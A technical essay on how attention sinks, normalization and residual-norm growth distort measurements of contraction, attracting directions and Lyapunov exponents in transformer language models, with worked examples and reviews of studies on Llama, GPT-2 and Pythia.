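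### Four distortions in measures of contraction

Here, a sink state is the state of a token that is an attention sink and also carries a massive activation. A measurement that includes sink states can show contraction or expansion that the other tokens do not undergo.

A single attention sink can make the mean norm unrepresentative of ordinary tokens. In a 16-token prompt where the sink state has norm 1,000 and the other 15 states have norm 10, the mean norm is 71.9 and the median is 10. This also distorts any relative distance that divides by the mean norm. Two orthogonal ordinary states are 14.1 apart. Their relative distance is 1.41 before the massive activation appears, when the mean norm is 10, and 0.20 afterward, when the mean is 71.9. That is an 86 percent drop, although neither state has changed. Excluding the sink from the mean keeps the relative distance at 1.41.

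**Agreement between sink states.** If two prompts both begin with the BOS token, its state is identical in both at every layer, because it can attend only to itself. The distance is always zero, so the contraction ratio is zero divided by zero. If the prompts begin with different words and no BOS token, the two first states converge in angle when the step-up block adds almost the same large vector to each. In the example with 4,096 coordinates, adding the massive value reduces the cosine distance from 1 to 0.004. The raw distance stays at about 90, because the same value is added to both states. This angular convergence takes place in one or two blocks and at one position, so it is not evidence that states converge in the rest of the prompt.

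**Mean pooling.** Some studies represent a prompt by the average of its tokens' states, so the similarity between two prompts' sink states carries over to their averages. For example, suppose two 16-token prompts share one sink state of norm 1,000, and each has 15 other states of norm 10. These other states are all orthogonal to the sink and to each other, both within and between prompts.

The sum of the states in each prompt has a squared norm of 1,000² + 15 × 10², or 1,001,500. The inner product of the two sums is 1,000,000, all from the sink, so their cosine similarity is 0.9985 and their cosine distance is 0.0015. Without the sink, the inner product is zero and the cosine distance is 1.

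| Two mean-pooled prompts | With the sink | Without the sink |
|---|---|---|
| Norm of each average | 62.5 | 2.58 |
| Raw distance | 3.42 | 3.65 |
| Raw distance divided by the norm | 0.055 | 1.41 |
| Cosine distance | 0.0015 | 1 |

The shared sink cancels out of the raw distance, which is √3000/16 with the sink included and √3000/15 without it, differing only because of the number of tokens in the average. Including the sink brings the cosine distance close to zero, even though the two prompts have nothing else in common.

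The effect shrinks slowly as prompts get longer. With n ordinary tokens, the cosine distance in this example is 100n/(1,000,000 + 100n), which is only 0.09 for 1,000 tokens. In real models, ordinary tokens partly point in the same direction, so their sum grows faster with n and the sink's influence falls sooner. For the same reason, the cosine distance without the sink would be less than 1. Normalizing each state to length one before averaging removes most of the distortion, because the sink then counts as one token in 16, and the cosine distance becomes 0.94.

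If a late step-down block cancels most of the shared sink state in this example, reducing its norm from 1,000 to 10, the cosine distance between the pooled prompts jumps from 0.0015 to 0.94. Under the definition of contraction used here, this is a more than 600-fold expansion in one block, although the 30 ordinary states have not changed and the raw distance is still 3.42. A researcher could easily mistake the jump for a new phase in the model's dynamics. If the ordinary tokens instead grow from norm 10 to norm 100 while the sink stays at 1,000, as in the pattern Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues describe, the cosine distance rises more gradually, to 0.13, and the raw distance increases tenfold.

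The sink token's direction also changes abruptly. It stays nearly constant for most of the network, and then an update of nearly equal length and opposite direction cancels most of the state. The remainder may point in almost any direction. In Llama 3 8B, this happens in the last block, so comparing the sink token's earlier states with its endpoint would show a sudden change at the final step. Excluding the sink token removes these jumps, but not the late norm growth of ordinary tokens.

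### Do other tokens turn toward the sink?

*OrthoRank* (Shin, Oh and Oh, 2025) seems to show that ordinary tokens converge on the sink. Shin and colleagues measured cosine similarity between the normalized states that enter each attention block. In Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B, the similarity between the first token and the others drops sharply just after the sink forms, at layers 4 and 2 respectively, then tends to rise with depth. The sink's direction changes little over these later layers, with its similarity to itself across layers staying near 1 in Mistral and at about 0.8 or above in Llama. They conclude that the other tokens gradually align with a nearly stationary sink.

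This is angular contraction between tokens of one sequence, and it starts from a low point in similarity that the sink creates by turning away from the other tokens. It doesn't show whether different prompts converge or whether a displaced token returns to its path. The sample is also small, since most of the similarity plots come from the first 101 tokens of one Wikipedia article. Shin and colleagues removed the newlines from this text because they can create additional sinks.

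Shin and colleagues found no consistent change with depth when they replaced the sink with a token from the middle of the text and compared it with other ordinary tokens in several Llama models. Tokens that all approach one direction must eventually approach each other, but the effect is small at first. If two tokens each have cosine c with the sink, this shared component contributes only c² to the cosine between them. A rise in c from 0 to 0.3 adds 0.09, which changes in the rest of their states can easily hide. Ordinary tokens may therefore acquire a modest component along the sink's direction without forming a cluster.

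Attention to the sink could supply such a component. The paper *Attention Sinks* argues that sinks "catch" a sequence of tokens and "tag" them with a common direction. However, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues describe the BOS token as contributing almost nothing to the tokens that attend to it, which would make any tag it adds weak. The two accounts may apply to different sinks, because *Attention Sinks* also covers punctuation, whose role as a sink depends on the prompt.

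*OrthoRank* saves computation by fully updating, at a given layer, only the third of tokens most nearly orthogonal to the sink. In most models and layers tested, this harmed predictions less than updating a random third or the least orthogonal third. The angle to the sink therefore gives some information about which tokens need updating, but this does not show that the sink attracts them.

### Compression of the middle layers

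Several groups have found that representations in the middle layers seem to occupy very few dimensions. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues trace this largely to the BOS token. They arrange the states of one prompt as the rows of a matrix. Each squared singular value is the rows' total squared length along one of a set of orthogonal directions. Dividing these values by their sum gives shares p₁, p₂ and so on, whose entropy −Σ p log p is low when a few directions account for almost all of the squared length.

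Let M be the squared norm of the sink state and R the sum of the squared norms of the other states. The largest squared singular value, σ₁², is the greatest sum of squared projections that the rows have on any single direction. The direction of the sink is one candidate, and it gives

σ₁² ≥ M + αR

where α, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the other states align with the sink. The top direction's share of the total is therefore at least (M + αR)/(M + R). In the 16-token example, M is 1,000,000, R is 1,500 and α is zero, so one direction holds 99.85 percent of the total. The entropy is 0.02 bits. Without the sink row, it is log₂ 15, or 3.9 bits. The other 15 states are exactly as spread out in both cases, so low entropy is no evidence that they have moved closer together.

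The paper also tests this in trained models. Across six models and about 7,500 math problems, layer-to-layer changes in the BOS norm correlate with changes in entropy at −0.9 on average. In LLaMA3 8B, the researchers removed the first feed-forward block's write to the BOS token. The token's norm then stayed within a factor of two of the other tokens' norms, the sinks disappeared, and the entropy stayed between 0.4 and 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02. In Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B, massive activations form in more than one stage, and the compression disappeared only when the researchers removed every stage. They also mention cases in which sinks persist after the compression disappears.

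This is good evidence that a single token causes most of the measured compression in these models. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also suggest that compression makes middle layers useful for tasks such as classification, where simple classifiers do best at 25 to 75 percent of the depth. The theorem does not support this suggestion, because a sink row with a large norm lowers the entropy without simplifying the other rows. The ablation also differs from leaving the sink out of the calculation, because it changes the information later tokens can get from the BOS token and so may change their states.

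### Finding the tokens to leave out

Dropping the first token is simple but may not be enough. Periods and newlines can also carry massive activations, and *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) identifies further sinks in some models that behave differently from the BOS sink. A fixed list of coordinates would not work across models either. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* compared three training runs of Pythia-410m that differed only in their random seed, and one run shared none of its three largest sink coordinates with another. The position of the sink also varied between seeds.

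A safer method is to compare each token's norm with the median norm at the same layer and to check separately how much attention the token receives, because a sink need not have an extreme norm. The comparison with the median also works for Gemma 7B, where the gap between extreme and ordinary norms opens because the ordinary ones shrink. A token that stands out at any layer should be excluded from the average at every layer. Excluding it only where its norm is extreme would change the set of tokens partway through the network and create a new jump in the average.

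## How normalization and norm growth change the distance between trajectories

The states of ordinary tokens also grow in norm, so leaving sink tokens out of a measurement does not remove the effect of norm growth. Raw distance combines differences in norm and direction between two states, while the normalized copies that the blocks take as input differ only in direction (apart from the learned gains).

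### Raw and normalized distance at one layer

Take two states at the same layer with norms r and s, and let t be the angle between them. By the law of cosines, their squared distance is r² + s² − 2rs cos t, which rearranges to

raw distance² = (r − s)² + 2rs(1 − cos t)

The norm term, (r − s)², is zero when the norms are equal. The angle term is the cosine distance, 1 − cos t, multiplied by 2rs. RMSNorm without its gain gives both states the norm √d, where d is the width of the residual stream (its number of coordinates). The norm term then vanishes, which leaves

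normalized distance² = 2d(1 − cos t)

The distance between normalized copies depends only on the angle between them, so the cosine distance determines it. The two distances contract by different factors because cosine distance is proportional to the square of normalized distance. If the normalized distance halves, the cosine distance falls to a quarter of its original value.

For example, in a model with 4,096 coordinates, a state of norm 100 is 25 away from a state of norm 125 with the same direction. It is also 25 away from another state of norm 100 at an angle of 14.4 degrees to it. After RMSNorm, the distance is zero for the pair that differs only in norm and 16 for the pair that differs only in angle.

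The norm term matters most for states that already point in nearly the same direction. Suppose two norms differ by 3 percent, about the spread Guda measured across similar prompts. The norm term then makes up 0.3 percent of the squared raw distance when the states are 30 degrees apart, and about three-quarters when they are 1 degree apart. Studies that compare a slightly displaced copy of a state with the original can easily involve angles this small.

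### Small displacements

For small displacements, the Jacobian of the normalization gives a simpler formula. Let x be a state with norm r and direction u = x/r, and let δ be a small displacement with a radial part along u and a tangential part perpendicular to u. To first order, the radial part changes only the norm of x, and the tangential part turns x through an angle, in radians, equal to the length of that part divided by r.

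RMSNorm keeps the direction and scales it to length √d. The normalized copy therefore moves by the tangential part of δ times √d/r. Written as a matrix, the Jacobian is

J = (√d/r)(I − uuᵀ)

where I is the identity matrix and subtracting uuᵀ removes the radial part. In the model with 4,096 coordinates, a tangential displacement of length 1 moves the normalized copy by 0.64 if the state has norm 100, and by 0.16 if it has norm 400. A radial displacement does not move the copy at all, unless it is large enough to carry the state through zero and reverse its direction.

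*A Geometric Analysis of Sign-Magnitude Asymmetry in a ReLU + RMSNorm Block* (2026) proves this formula and shows that its error is of order √d‖δ‖²/r². As a fraction of the predicted movement, the error is roughly the length of the displacement divided by the norm of the state. For a state of norm 100 and a displacement with radial and tangential parts of 10 each, the formula predicts a movement of 6.4, and the exact value is 5.8. For a tangential displacement as long as the state itself, it predicts 64, and the exact value is 49. Results for very small displacements therefore do not carry over exactly to experiments that move a state a long way.

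*Chaos in reason* (2026) describes normalization as the "folding" that counteracts the stretching in attention and MLP blocks. This is partly right, because if a block multiplies the state and a displacement by the same factor, the next normalization divides that factor out. But normalization does not always make displacements smaller, because √d/r can be greater than one. The table shows √d/r for five models, using the average norms that Gupta and colleagues measured across all layers.

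| Model | √d | Average norm of the state | √d divided by that norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 45.3 | 811.8 | 0.06 |
| GPT-2 XL | 40.0 | 236.9 | 0.17 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 64.0 | 216.0 | 0.30 |
| Llama-2-7B | 64.0 | 44.3 | 1.44 |
| Llama-3-8B | 64.0 | 12.1 | 5.28 |

At the average norm in Llama-3-8B, RMSNorm makes a tangential displacement about five times longer, while in GPT-Neo, LayerNorm makes it about 18 times shorter. These differences mostly reflect the scale on which each model stores its states. RMSNorm by itself removes the radial part of a small displacement and scales both the tangential part and the state by √d/r, so the tangential part stays the same fraction of the vector's length.

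The radial part is usually a small share of a displacement, because it is only one direction among thousands. In d dimensions, a displacement in a random direction has on average 1/d of its squared length along the state. Everett (2026), in *Transforming Rank*, similarly finds that in untrained networks, removing this direction has a negligible effect on the number of independent directions that survive to the output, compared with the effect of how strongly each block's response is weighted relative to the unchanged residual stream.

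*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* notes that the factor 1/r also applies in the backward pass, so the gradient through the normalization is smaller when the state has a large norm.

The same Jacobian describes how a displacement of the endpoint affects the model's predictions. *Simulated Adoption* (2026) multiplies it by w, the output head's weight vector for a given token. Without the constant √d and the gain, the change in that token's score is approximately

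(⟨w, δ⟩ − ⟨w, u⟩⟨u, δ⟩)/r

If δ shortens the state without changing its direction, the two inner-product terms cancel and no score changes. Two endpoints can therefore be far apart in raw distance and still give exactly the same predictions.

### Mean subtraction and learned gains

LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the coordinates before it rescales the state. The distance between its copies, before the gain and shift, depends on the angle between the two centered states. The cosine of this angle is the ordinary correlation coefficient between the two lists of coordinates. *KiteNorm* (2026) gives the full Jacobian as

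J = (1/σ) Diag(γ) (I − 11ᵀ/d − zzᵀ/d)

where **1** is the vector of ones, z is the centered state divided by its standard deviation σ, and Diag(γ) is a diagonal matrix of the gains. The expression in the last pair of brackets removes two perpendicular directions, the direction of **1** and that of the centered state, and leaves all others unchanged. The factor 1/σ equals √d divided by the norm of the centered state, so it has the same role as √d/r in RMSNorm.

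In most of the models that Gupta and colleagues studied, subtracting the mean barely changes distances because the mean is already close to zero. The exception is GPT-2 XL, whose states are on average at 101.5 degrees to the vector of ones, which corresponds to a component of about 20 percent of the norm. If every state had exactly this component, subtracting it would increase all cosine distances by about 4 percent and leave every contraction ratio unchanged. The subtraction could affect the ratios only if the size of the component changed with depth or differed between states.

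The learned gain γ has a larger effect. It multiplies each coordinate by its own number, an operation that *Gradient Heterogeneity Complements Hessian Heterogeneity in Transformer Optimization* (2025) also writes as Diag(γ). If u and v are the directions of two states, the squared distance between their RMSNorm copies becomes

d · Σ γᵢ²(uᵢ − vᵢ)²

Each layer has its own gains, so this distance can change even when the two directions stay the same. Suppose two directions differ by 0.3 in one coordinate and by 0.4 in another. If the gains for these coordinates are 1 and 0.5 at one layer but 0.5 and 1 at a later one, the weighted difference rises from 0.36 to 0.43, an apparent expansion of 18 percent. But if the difference between two states is spread evenly over thousands of coordinates, the gains act almost like a single common factor.

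LayerNorm's learned shift β adds the same vector to both copies, so it cancels out of the Euclidean distance between them. It still affects the angle, because adding a large common vector makes the two copies point in more similar directions.

Gupta and colleagues measured the angle between each state and its normalized copy, after applying the gain and any shift. Before attention blocks, the angle averaged 20 degrees in Llama-3-8B, 30 degrees in GPT-2 XL and 49 degrees in GPT-Neo. RMSNorm without a gain doesn't rotate a vector, so the gain causes all of the rotation in Llama. In the other two models, mean subtraction and the shift also contribute.

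The gains also change the length of the copies, by more than the marginal amount Gupta and colleagues describe. In their measurements of Llama-3-8B, the copies have an average norm of 29 before attention blocks and 21 before MLP blocks, compared with 64 for RMSNorm without a gain. In GPT-Neo, the norm before attention blocks is 6.7 instead of 45. Lengths measured after the gain is applied are therefore not directly comparable across models or between types of blocks.

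Any distance that includes the gain is also somewhat arbitrary. Doubling γ and halving the weights of the linear map that follows it gives exactly the same model but doubles the distance between the copies. A distance measured before the gain avoids this problem, but it weights all coordinates equally, which the next block may not do.

### Contraction rates with a growing norm

To follow two trajectories through several layers, let D(ℓ) be the raw distance between them after layer ℓ, and let R(ℓ) be the length used as a scale, such as the average of their two norms. The relative distance is q = D/R. Taking logarithms of the change from layer ℓ to a later layer m gives

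log[q(m)/q(ℓ)] = log[D(m)/D(ℓ)] − log[R(m)/R(ℓ)]

Dividing by the number of layers turns each term into an average rate per layer:

relative rate = raw rate − rate of norm growth

This equation is exact even if the growth is not smoothly exponential. It implies that relative distance contracts whenever the raw distance grows more slowly than the norm. If the two trajectories have equal norms at each layer, the relative distance is 2 sin(t/2), so the equation also applies to the normalized distance. If their norms differ, the relative distance still includes some of that difference.

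For example, a raw gap could grow by a factor of 1.02 per layer in a 48-layer model whose norms grow by a factor of 1.045 per layer, the rate in the middle of GPT-2 XL.

| | Per layer | After 48 layers | Logarithmic rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw distance | 1.020 | 2.59 | 0.020 |
| Norm | 1.045 | 8.27 | 0.044 |
| Relative distance | 0.976 | 0.31 | −0.024 |

The raw distance expands 2.6-fold, while the relative distance shrinks to less than a third.

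A constant raw distance is a useful baseline for such results. If later blocks wrote exactly the same vectors in two runs, the raw distance between the runs would never change. But if the norm grew 4.5 percent per layer, their relative distance would fall to 12 percent of its initial value over 48 layers, even though no block had corrected the difference.

Real blocks do not behave exactly like this. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* points out that a vector added to the residual stream also changes every later write to that token, through attention and the nonlinearities of the MLP and normalization. These changes can make the raw distance larger or smaller. The baseline shows how much the relative distance would shrink without them. At 4.5 percent norm growth, the raw distance is shrinking only if the relative distance falls by more than 4.3 percent per layer.

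The effect can also reverse. In the EleutherAI models whose norms fall near the end of the network, a constant raw distance between trajectories grows relative to the state's norm, so an apparent late expansion could come from the falling norm.

### Converging directions without an attracting point

In a simple linear system, the directions of states can converge while the states move apart. If each layer multiplies the first coordinate of every state by 1.10 and the second by 1.02, the perpendicular states (1, 1) and (1, −1) become approximately (17.4, 1.8) and (17.4, −1.8) after 30 layers.

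| | At the start | After 30 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Raw distance | 2.00 | 3.62 |
| Norm of each state | 1.41 | 17.5 |
| Raw distance divided by the norm | 1.41 | 0.21 |
| Angle | 90° | 11.9° |

This map leaves only the origin in place and moves every other state away from it, so it has no attracting point. It does have an attracting direction, (1, 0), because the second coordinate shrinks relative to the first by a factor of 1.02/1.10, or 0.927, at every layer. Every state turns toward this direction except those exactly on the second axis.

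If we move one of these states, (1, 1), by 0.1 in its second coordinate, the distance between the displaced copy and the original grows to 0.18 after 30 layers, but falls from 7 percent to 1 percent of the norm. The raw distance would shrink only if the second coordinate's factor were less than 1, whereas the directions converge as long as it is less than 1.10.

### The separate motion of norm and direction

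In a transformer, the norm also controls how fast the direction changes. Treating depth as continuous time, let F be the rate at which the blocks add to a state x = ru. A dot marks a rate of change, so differentiating the product gives ẋ = ṙu + ru̇ = F. Since u always has length one, it can change only perpendicular to itself. Separating F into its radial and tangential parts therefore gives

ṙ = ⟨u, F⟩

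u̇ = (1/r)(I − uuᵀ)F

These polar equations appear in *Normalization in Attention Dynamics* and *Feed-Forward Steering in Transformer Residual Dynamics* (Mudarisov, Burtsev and State, 2026). Only the tangential part of a write turns the state, and for a write of given length the angular speed falls as 1/r. Mudarisov and colleagues also give an exact version for separate layers, where the tangential part of the change in direction equals the tangential part of the layer's writes divided by the new norm.

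*Normalization in Attention Dynamics* applies these equations to a simplified transformer with attention but no MLP blocks, where the tokens of one sequence start perpendicular with equal norms. In the late stages, the cosine similarity between tokens changes at a rate proportional to 1/time³ under pre-norm, whereas the rate decays exponentially under post-norm. Integrating the pre-norm rate gives a remaining cosine distance that falls as 1/time² and an angle that falls as 1/time.

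In the same model, however, the raw distance between two tokens grows at every moment. Each token attends more to itself than to any other token, so the difference between two tokens' writes points the same way as the difference between their states. In the late stages, the norm grows in proportion to time while the angle between the tokens falls toward zero as 1/time, so their product, which is approximately the raw distance, approaches a constant.

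A trained model may not follow this pattern, because its MLP blocks also turn the states. Mudarisov and colleagues compared the tangential part of each attention write with the direction in which the state turned. The average cosine was 0.59 in GPT-2 and 0.37 in Llama-3-8B, so attention alone predicts rather poorly how directions change in the larger model.

Norm growth can also make a single trajectory's direction settle without any attractor. Suppose the tangential writes have constant length and the norm grows by 4.5 percent per layer. If the first layer turns the state by 1 degree, even infinitely many layers can turn it by only about 23 degrees in total. Two trajectories can each settle in this way while pointing in different directions. In trained models, writes usually grow with depth too, which weakens the effect.

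Later residual-stream states resemble earlier ones even when the layers' updates are orthogonal. If the state starts at zero and each layer adds a vector of the same length, orthogonal to all the previous ones, the cosine between the states after layers ℓ and m is √(ℓ/m) for ℓ < m. In a 48-layer model, the state after layer 24 has a cosine of 0.71 with the final state, and the state after layer 43 has a cosine of 0.95.

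Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, use this kind of accumulation as a baseline. Their effective depth equals the number of layers, L, if the representations at different layers are unrelated, and 1 if they are all the same. Orthogonal writes give an effective depth of 2L/(L + 1), which is always below two. In 15 of the 16 language models they tested, the measured value was 20 to 44 percent below this baseline, which they attribute largely to correlations between the writes.

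The remaining model, Gemma-3-12B, was 17.6 percent above the baseline, but it fell below the baseline, like the other models, when Gahtan and colleagues rescaled each token's state to length one before averaging the tokens of a passage. This was probably because the first token's large norm no longer dominated the average. Their measure compares layers of one model, not different trajectories, but the reversal shows that the choice of normalization can change the sign of a result in a trained network.

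### A test for attracting directions

Mudarisov and colleagues looked for attracting directions in four trained models: GPT-2, GPT-2-large, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B. They approximated the motion of a token's direction by a fixed field F(u) = Vu + Φ(u), where the matrix V represents attention and Φ is the MLP's output. The approximation applies near a cluster of tokens with similar directions. A critical direction is one where F(u) = ρu, so the update changes the state's norm but not its direction, and the norm grows at rate ρ.

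The response of nearby directions depends on the matrix

J = (I − uuᵀ)(V + DΦ(u) − ρI)

applied to tangential displacements, where DΦ(u) is the Jacobian of the MLP. If all its eigenvalues have negative real parts, nearby directions converge on the critical one, which Mudarisov and colleagues call a residual attractor.

The term −ρI has the same role as the rate of norm growth in the rate equation. Suppose V and DΦ(u) stretch a tangential displacement at a rate κ. The displacement shrinks relative to the state if κ is less than ρ, but its raw length shrinks only if κ is negative. If κ is between zero and ρ, directions converge on a residual attractor while raw distances grow, as with the direction (1, 0) in the linear example. In a pre-norm model, the norm divides both rates, which slows the motion but does not change these conditions.

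The search accepted a direction as a candidate if the tangential part of F was at most 5 percent of F's length, which puts F within about 2.9 degrees of the line along u. Of the 140 candidates, 8 were attractor-like, 116 were saddle-like (nearby directions converge on them from some sides and move away on others), and 16 were repelling. The appendix instead lists 9 attractors among 111 candidates. The attractor-like share is about 6 percent by the first count and 8 percent by the second.

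This is evidence against trained models containing many directions that attract from every side, but it does not rule out widespread angular contraction. GPT-2's residual stream has 768 coordinates, so a candidate has 767 independent tangential directions, and expansion along just one of them makes it a saddle. Mudarisov and colleagues call their labels descriptive because the candidates are only approximately critical. The test also treats the field as fixed, whereas a state passes through each layer of a transformer only once.

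In the same study, attention often reduced the spread of token directions, and the MLP block after it often increased it again. A layer can therefore both contract and expand the angles between tokens, and a measurement taken once per layer would show only the combined effect.

### Does relative shrinkage count as contraction?

The main argument for treating relative shrinkage as real contraction is that the next block takes only the normalized state as input. If the other tokens are held fixed and a block's output changes by at most K times the change in its normalized input, then its outputs for two states at an angle t differ by at most 2K√d sin(t/2), no matter how large the raw distance is. This bound shrinks as the angle does. The same reasoning applies to the output head.

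An experiment by Mudarisov and colleagues supports the emphasis on direction. In six models, they kept only the tangential or only the radial part of each MLP write. Keeping only the tangential part raised prediction loss by 0.07 to 1.72, while keeping only the radial part raised it by 7.19 to 12.96, nearly as much as removing the MLP writes altogether. The radial part still matters somewhat, since removing it raised the loss. It changes the norm, which affects how far the rest of the same write, and every later write, can turn the state.

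*Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass* favors the explanation that norms grow because models overshadow old features instead of canceling them. This explanation also depends on relative size, because overshadowing can replace cancellation only if later blocks respond less to features that have become relatively small.

A counterargument is that a later block can apply large weights to a small component. Normalization shrinks a tangential difference but, apart from rounding error, does not erase it. In the 48-layer example, the relative distance falls to 0.31 of its initial value, so a late block would respond to the difference as strongly as an early block if its weights along that difference were 3.2 times as large. In the limit above, K can increase from layer to layer as the angle decreases. A nonlinearity can also turn a small difference into a large one, for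 example by moving an attention head's focus from one token to another.

Weight decay discourages this kind of compensation, although developers usually don't apply it to the gains. In early measurements of open models, the norms of the weights that blocks use to read the residual stream were also roughly stable across layers, which suggests that later blocks do not amplify everything they read. They could still have large weights for particular directions, because the norm of a whole matrix is a poor guide to how strongly it responds to any one direction.

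### The effective layer horizon

Removing old writes from the input to later blocks is one way to test whether those blocks use relatively small components. The effective layer horizon is the smallest k for which a model works about as well when each block reads only what the previous k layers wrote. Norm growth is a reason to expect such a horizon, because it steadily reduces the relative size of old writes.

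The programmer UFO-101 published code that tests this in GPT-2 XL on 100 texts, each cut to at most 100 tokens, from the Pile, a large collection of training text. Each block receives the actual writes of the last k layers, but the code replaces older writes with their averages over the texts. It does the same for the final state that goes into the output head.

With the shortest horizons, the model's prediction loss was nearly 9, compared with 3.14 for the intact model. The loss fell smoothly as k increased, most steeply between 10 and 25 layers, and then approached the intact model's. The smaller GPT-2 appeared to have too few layers to show a horizon.

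This result matters for distances between trajectories because a displacement that later blocks leave unchanged behaves like an old write, keeping its raw length while the norm of the state grows. The experiment suggests that in GPT-2 XL such a displacement has much less direct influence after about 25 layers, which supports the view that relative shrinkage is real contraction.

It is less clear that norm growth is the cause. If the norm grows 4.5 percent per layer, a write still has 64 percent of its initial relative size after 10 layers and 33 percent after 25. Neither fraction is negligible, so if blocks work without writes that old, the reason may be that they make little use of the content. Intermediate blocks may also have copied the useful part into newer writes, through which it still affects the output.

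The design of the experiment also makes the curve hard to interpret. With a horizon of 25, the first 25 of the model's 48 layers have none of their input replaced, so part of the improvement at longer horizons comes from altering fewer blocks. Replacing old writes with averages preserves whatever they have in common across texts, which makes them look less important than deleting them would. The experiment can also make old writes look too important. If a recent write cancels an old one, removing only the old one leaves the recent one with nothing to offset it, and the loss may rise even though no block was using the old content.

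Csordás and colleagues found evidence that at least some late layers in Llama 3.1 70B respond directly to what specific, much earlier layers wrote to the residual stream, even though the norm has grown in between. They removed one layer's contribution from the input of each later layer separately, without letting the resulting changes spread to other layers, and measured how much the later layer's write changed. Strong effects were sparse, but some linked layers that were far apart.

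They also skipped layers and let the changes spread through the rest of the network. Skipping a layer in the second half had little effect on what later layers wrote, but it affected the final predictions about as much as skipping an earlier layer. A displacement in these layers could therefore change the model's output even if later blocks barely respond to it.

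## Jacobians and Lyapunov exponents under different normalizations

A Jacobian gives a layer's response to every small displacement of its input, including displacements that no pair of texts would produce. The product of successive layers' Jacobians predicts how a small displacement grows or shrinks over the whole network. The result depends on which summary of this matrix the researcher reports and, as with any distance, on how they treat the growing norm.

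### Singular values and eigenvalues

A layer with Jacobian J turns a small displacement δ of its input into the displacement Jδ of its output. The singular values of J are the factors by which it stretches or shrinks a particular set of perpendicular directions. The largest, σmax, is the most that J can stretch any displacement. An eigenvalue λ is the factor by which J scales a direction v that satisfies Jv = λv. Complex eigenvalues come in pairs, and each pair corresponds to a plane that J rotates and scales by |λ|.

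σmax describes only one direction, so it can exceed one while almost every displacement shrinks. Suppose J triples one direction in a space of 4,096 dimensions and multiplies all the others by 0.9. A displacement in a random direction has only about 1/64 of its length along the tripled direction, so it shrinks by 10 percent. If later layers are the same, however, the tripled part takes over. The displacement stays below its original length for three layers and is 43 percent longer than at the start after the fourth. If each layer instead tripled a different direction, the growth would not accumulate in this way.

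A matrix can stretch some vectors even when all its eigenvalues are below one. The matrix with rows (0.9, 2) and (0, 0.9) has only the eigenvalue 0.9, but it stretches vectors in one direction by a factor of 2.35. It is non-normal, meaning its eigenvectors do not form a full perpendicular set. If 32 layers all applied this matrix, a displacement along the second axis would end up 2.4 times its original length, and it would take 44 layers to shrink below that original length. Eigenvalues below one guarantee shrinkage only when the same matrix acts many times, whereas a transformer has few layers and a different Jacobian at each.

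### The finite-time exponent

For L layers, Farid defines the finite-time Lyapunov exponent as

Λ = (1/L) log σmax(J(L−1) ⋯ J(1) J(0))

The largest finite-depth Lyapunov exponent is the average logarithmic growth per layer of the displacement that the whole stack stretches most. A positive value means at least one displacement ends up longer than it began, and a negative value means all of them end up shorter.

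For single layers, he reports a relative exponent, which subtracts the growth of the residual norm:

relative exponent = log σmax(J(ℓ)) − log(‖x(ℓ+1)‖/‖x(ℓ)‖)

Here x(ℓ) is the residual stream of all tokens in the context after layer ℓ. This is the rate equation for relative distance, applied to the direction that a single layer stretches most.

The relative exponent can still fail to detect converging directions. In the linear example with factors of 1.10 and 1.02, a displacement along the first axis eventually grows as fast as the norm, so the largest relative exponent approaches zero. The angles between states nevertheless shrink, with an exponent of log(1.02/1.10), or about −0.076 per layer. Measuring this convergence also requires removing the part of the displacement that points along the state.

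### Exponents in Pythia during training

Farid used public training checkpoints of two small language models, eleven from Pythia-70M (6 layers) and six from Pythia-160M (12 layers). Both sets run from the untrained network to the final step, 143,000. He cut or repeated eight short prompts to 16 tokens each and treated each layer as a map on the states of all 16 tokens together, which includes the effect of changing one token's state on later tokens. He estimated each σmax with ten rounds of power iteration, which repeatedly applies the Jacobian and its transpose to a trial vector. This method approaches σmax from below, so the estimates may be somewhat low.

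In the untrained models, the relative exponent falls with depth, from 1.20 to 0.53 in the smaller model and from 1.19 to 0.39 in the larger. Training raises it at every layer, though not steadily. At step 128, the exponent at the last layer of Pythia-70M has dropped from 0.53 to 0.22, and all the layers become more expansive after that. By the end of training, the mean exponent across layers is above 2 in both models, so a typical layer stretches its most sensitive direction about nine or ten times as much as the norm grows.

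The exponent of the whole stack changes much less. Farid compares the stack with its layers using a coherence ratio, which is the logarithm of the stack's σmax divided by the sum of the logarithms of the layers' σmax. A ratio of one would mean that each layer's most stretched output direction matches the next layer's most sensitive input direction. In both models, training makes the individual layers more sensitive but lowers the ratio, which means their expanding directions line up less.

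Farid doesn't subtract norm growth from the whole-stack exponent, so that exponent is not comparable with the relative exponents of single layers. His published values allow a correction. Dividing the whole-stack exponent by the coherence ratio gives the mean raw exponent per layer, and subtracting the mean relative exponent from this leaves the logarithmic growth of the norm. The last two rows of the table were calculated this way, with ranges where rounding matters.

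| | 70M, untrained | 70M, trained | 160M, untrained | 160M, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean relative exponent per layer | 0.75 | 2.32 | 0.59 | 2.17 |
| Whole-stack exponent, raw | 0.87 | about 1.1 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| Coherence ratio | 0.67 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| Implied norm growth per layer (log) | 0.55 | 0.7 to 1.0 | 0.28 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Implied whole-stack exponent, relative | 0.32 | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.17 | 0.03 to 0.2 |

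In both trained models, the most stretched displacement grows roughly a thousandfold in raw length from the first layer to the last. Relative to the residual-stream norm, it grows only by a factor of about 3 to 10 in Pythia-70M and 1.4 to 11 in Pythia-160M. Over training, the raw whole-stack exponent rises in both models, but the relative exponent shows no clear rise in either.

### Sink tokens in the subtracted norm

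The norm Farid subtracts covers the whole context, so a single sink token may dominate it. In the 16-token prompt from the discussion of sinks, one state jumps from norm 10 to norm 1,000 while the other 15 stay at 10, so the norm of the whole context rises from 40 to about 1,001. This lowers the relative exponent at that layer by 3.2, even for a displacement of an ordinary token whose own state has not changed.

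At later layers, the correction is instead too small. If the ordinary states double in length, the norm of the context increases by only 0.2 percent. If a displacement of an ordinary token also doubles, its size relative to that token's state is unchanged, but its relative exponent is 0.69, which looks like strong expansion.

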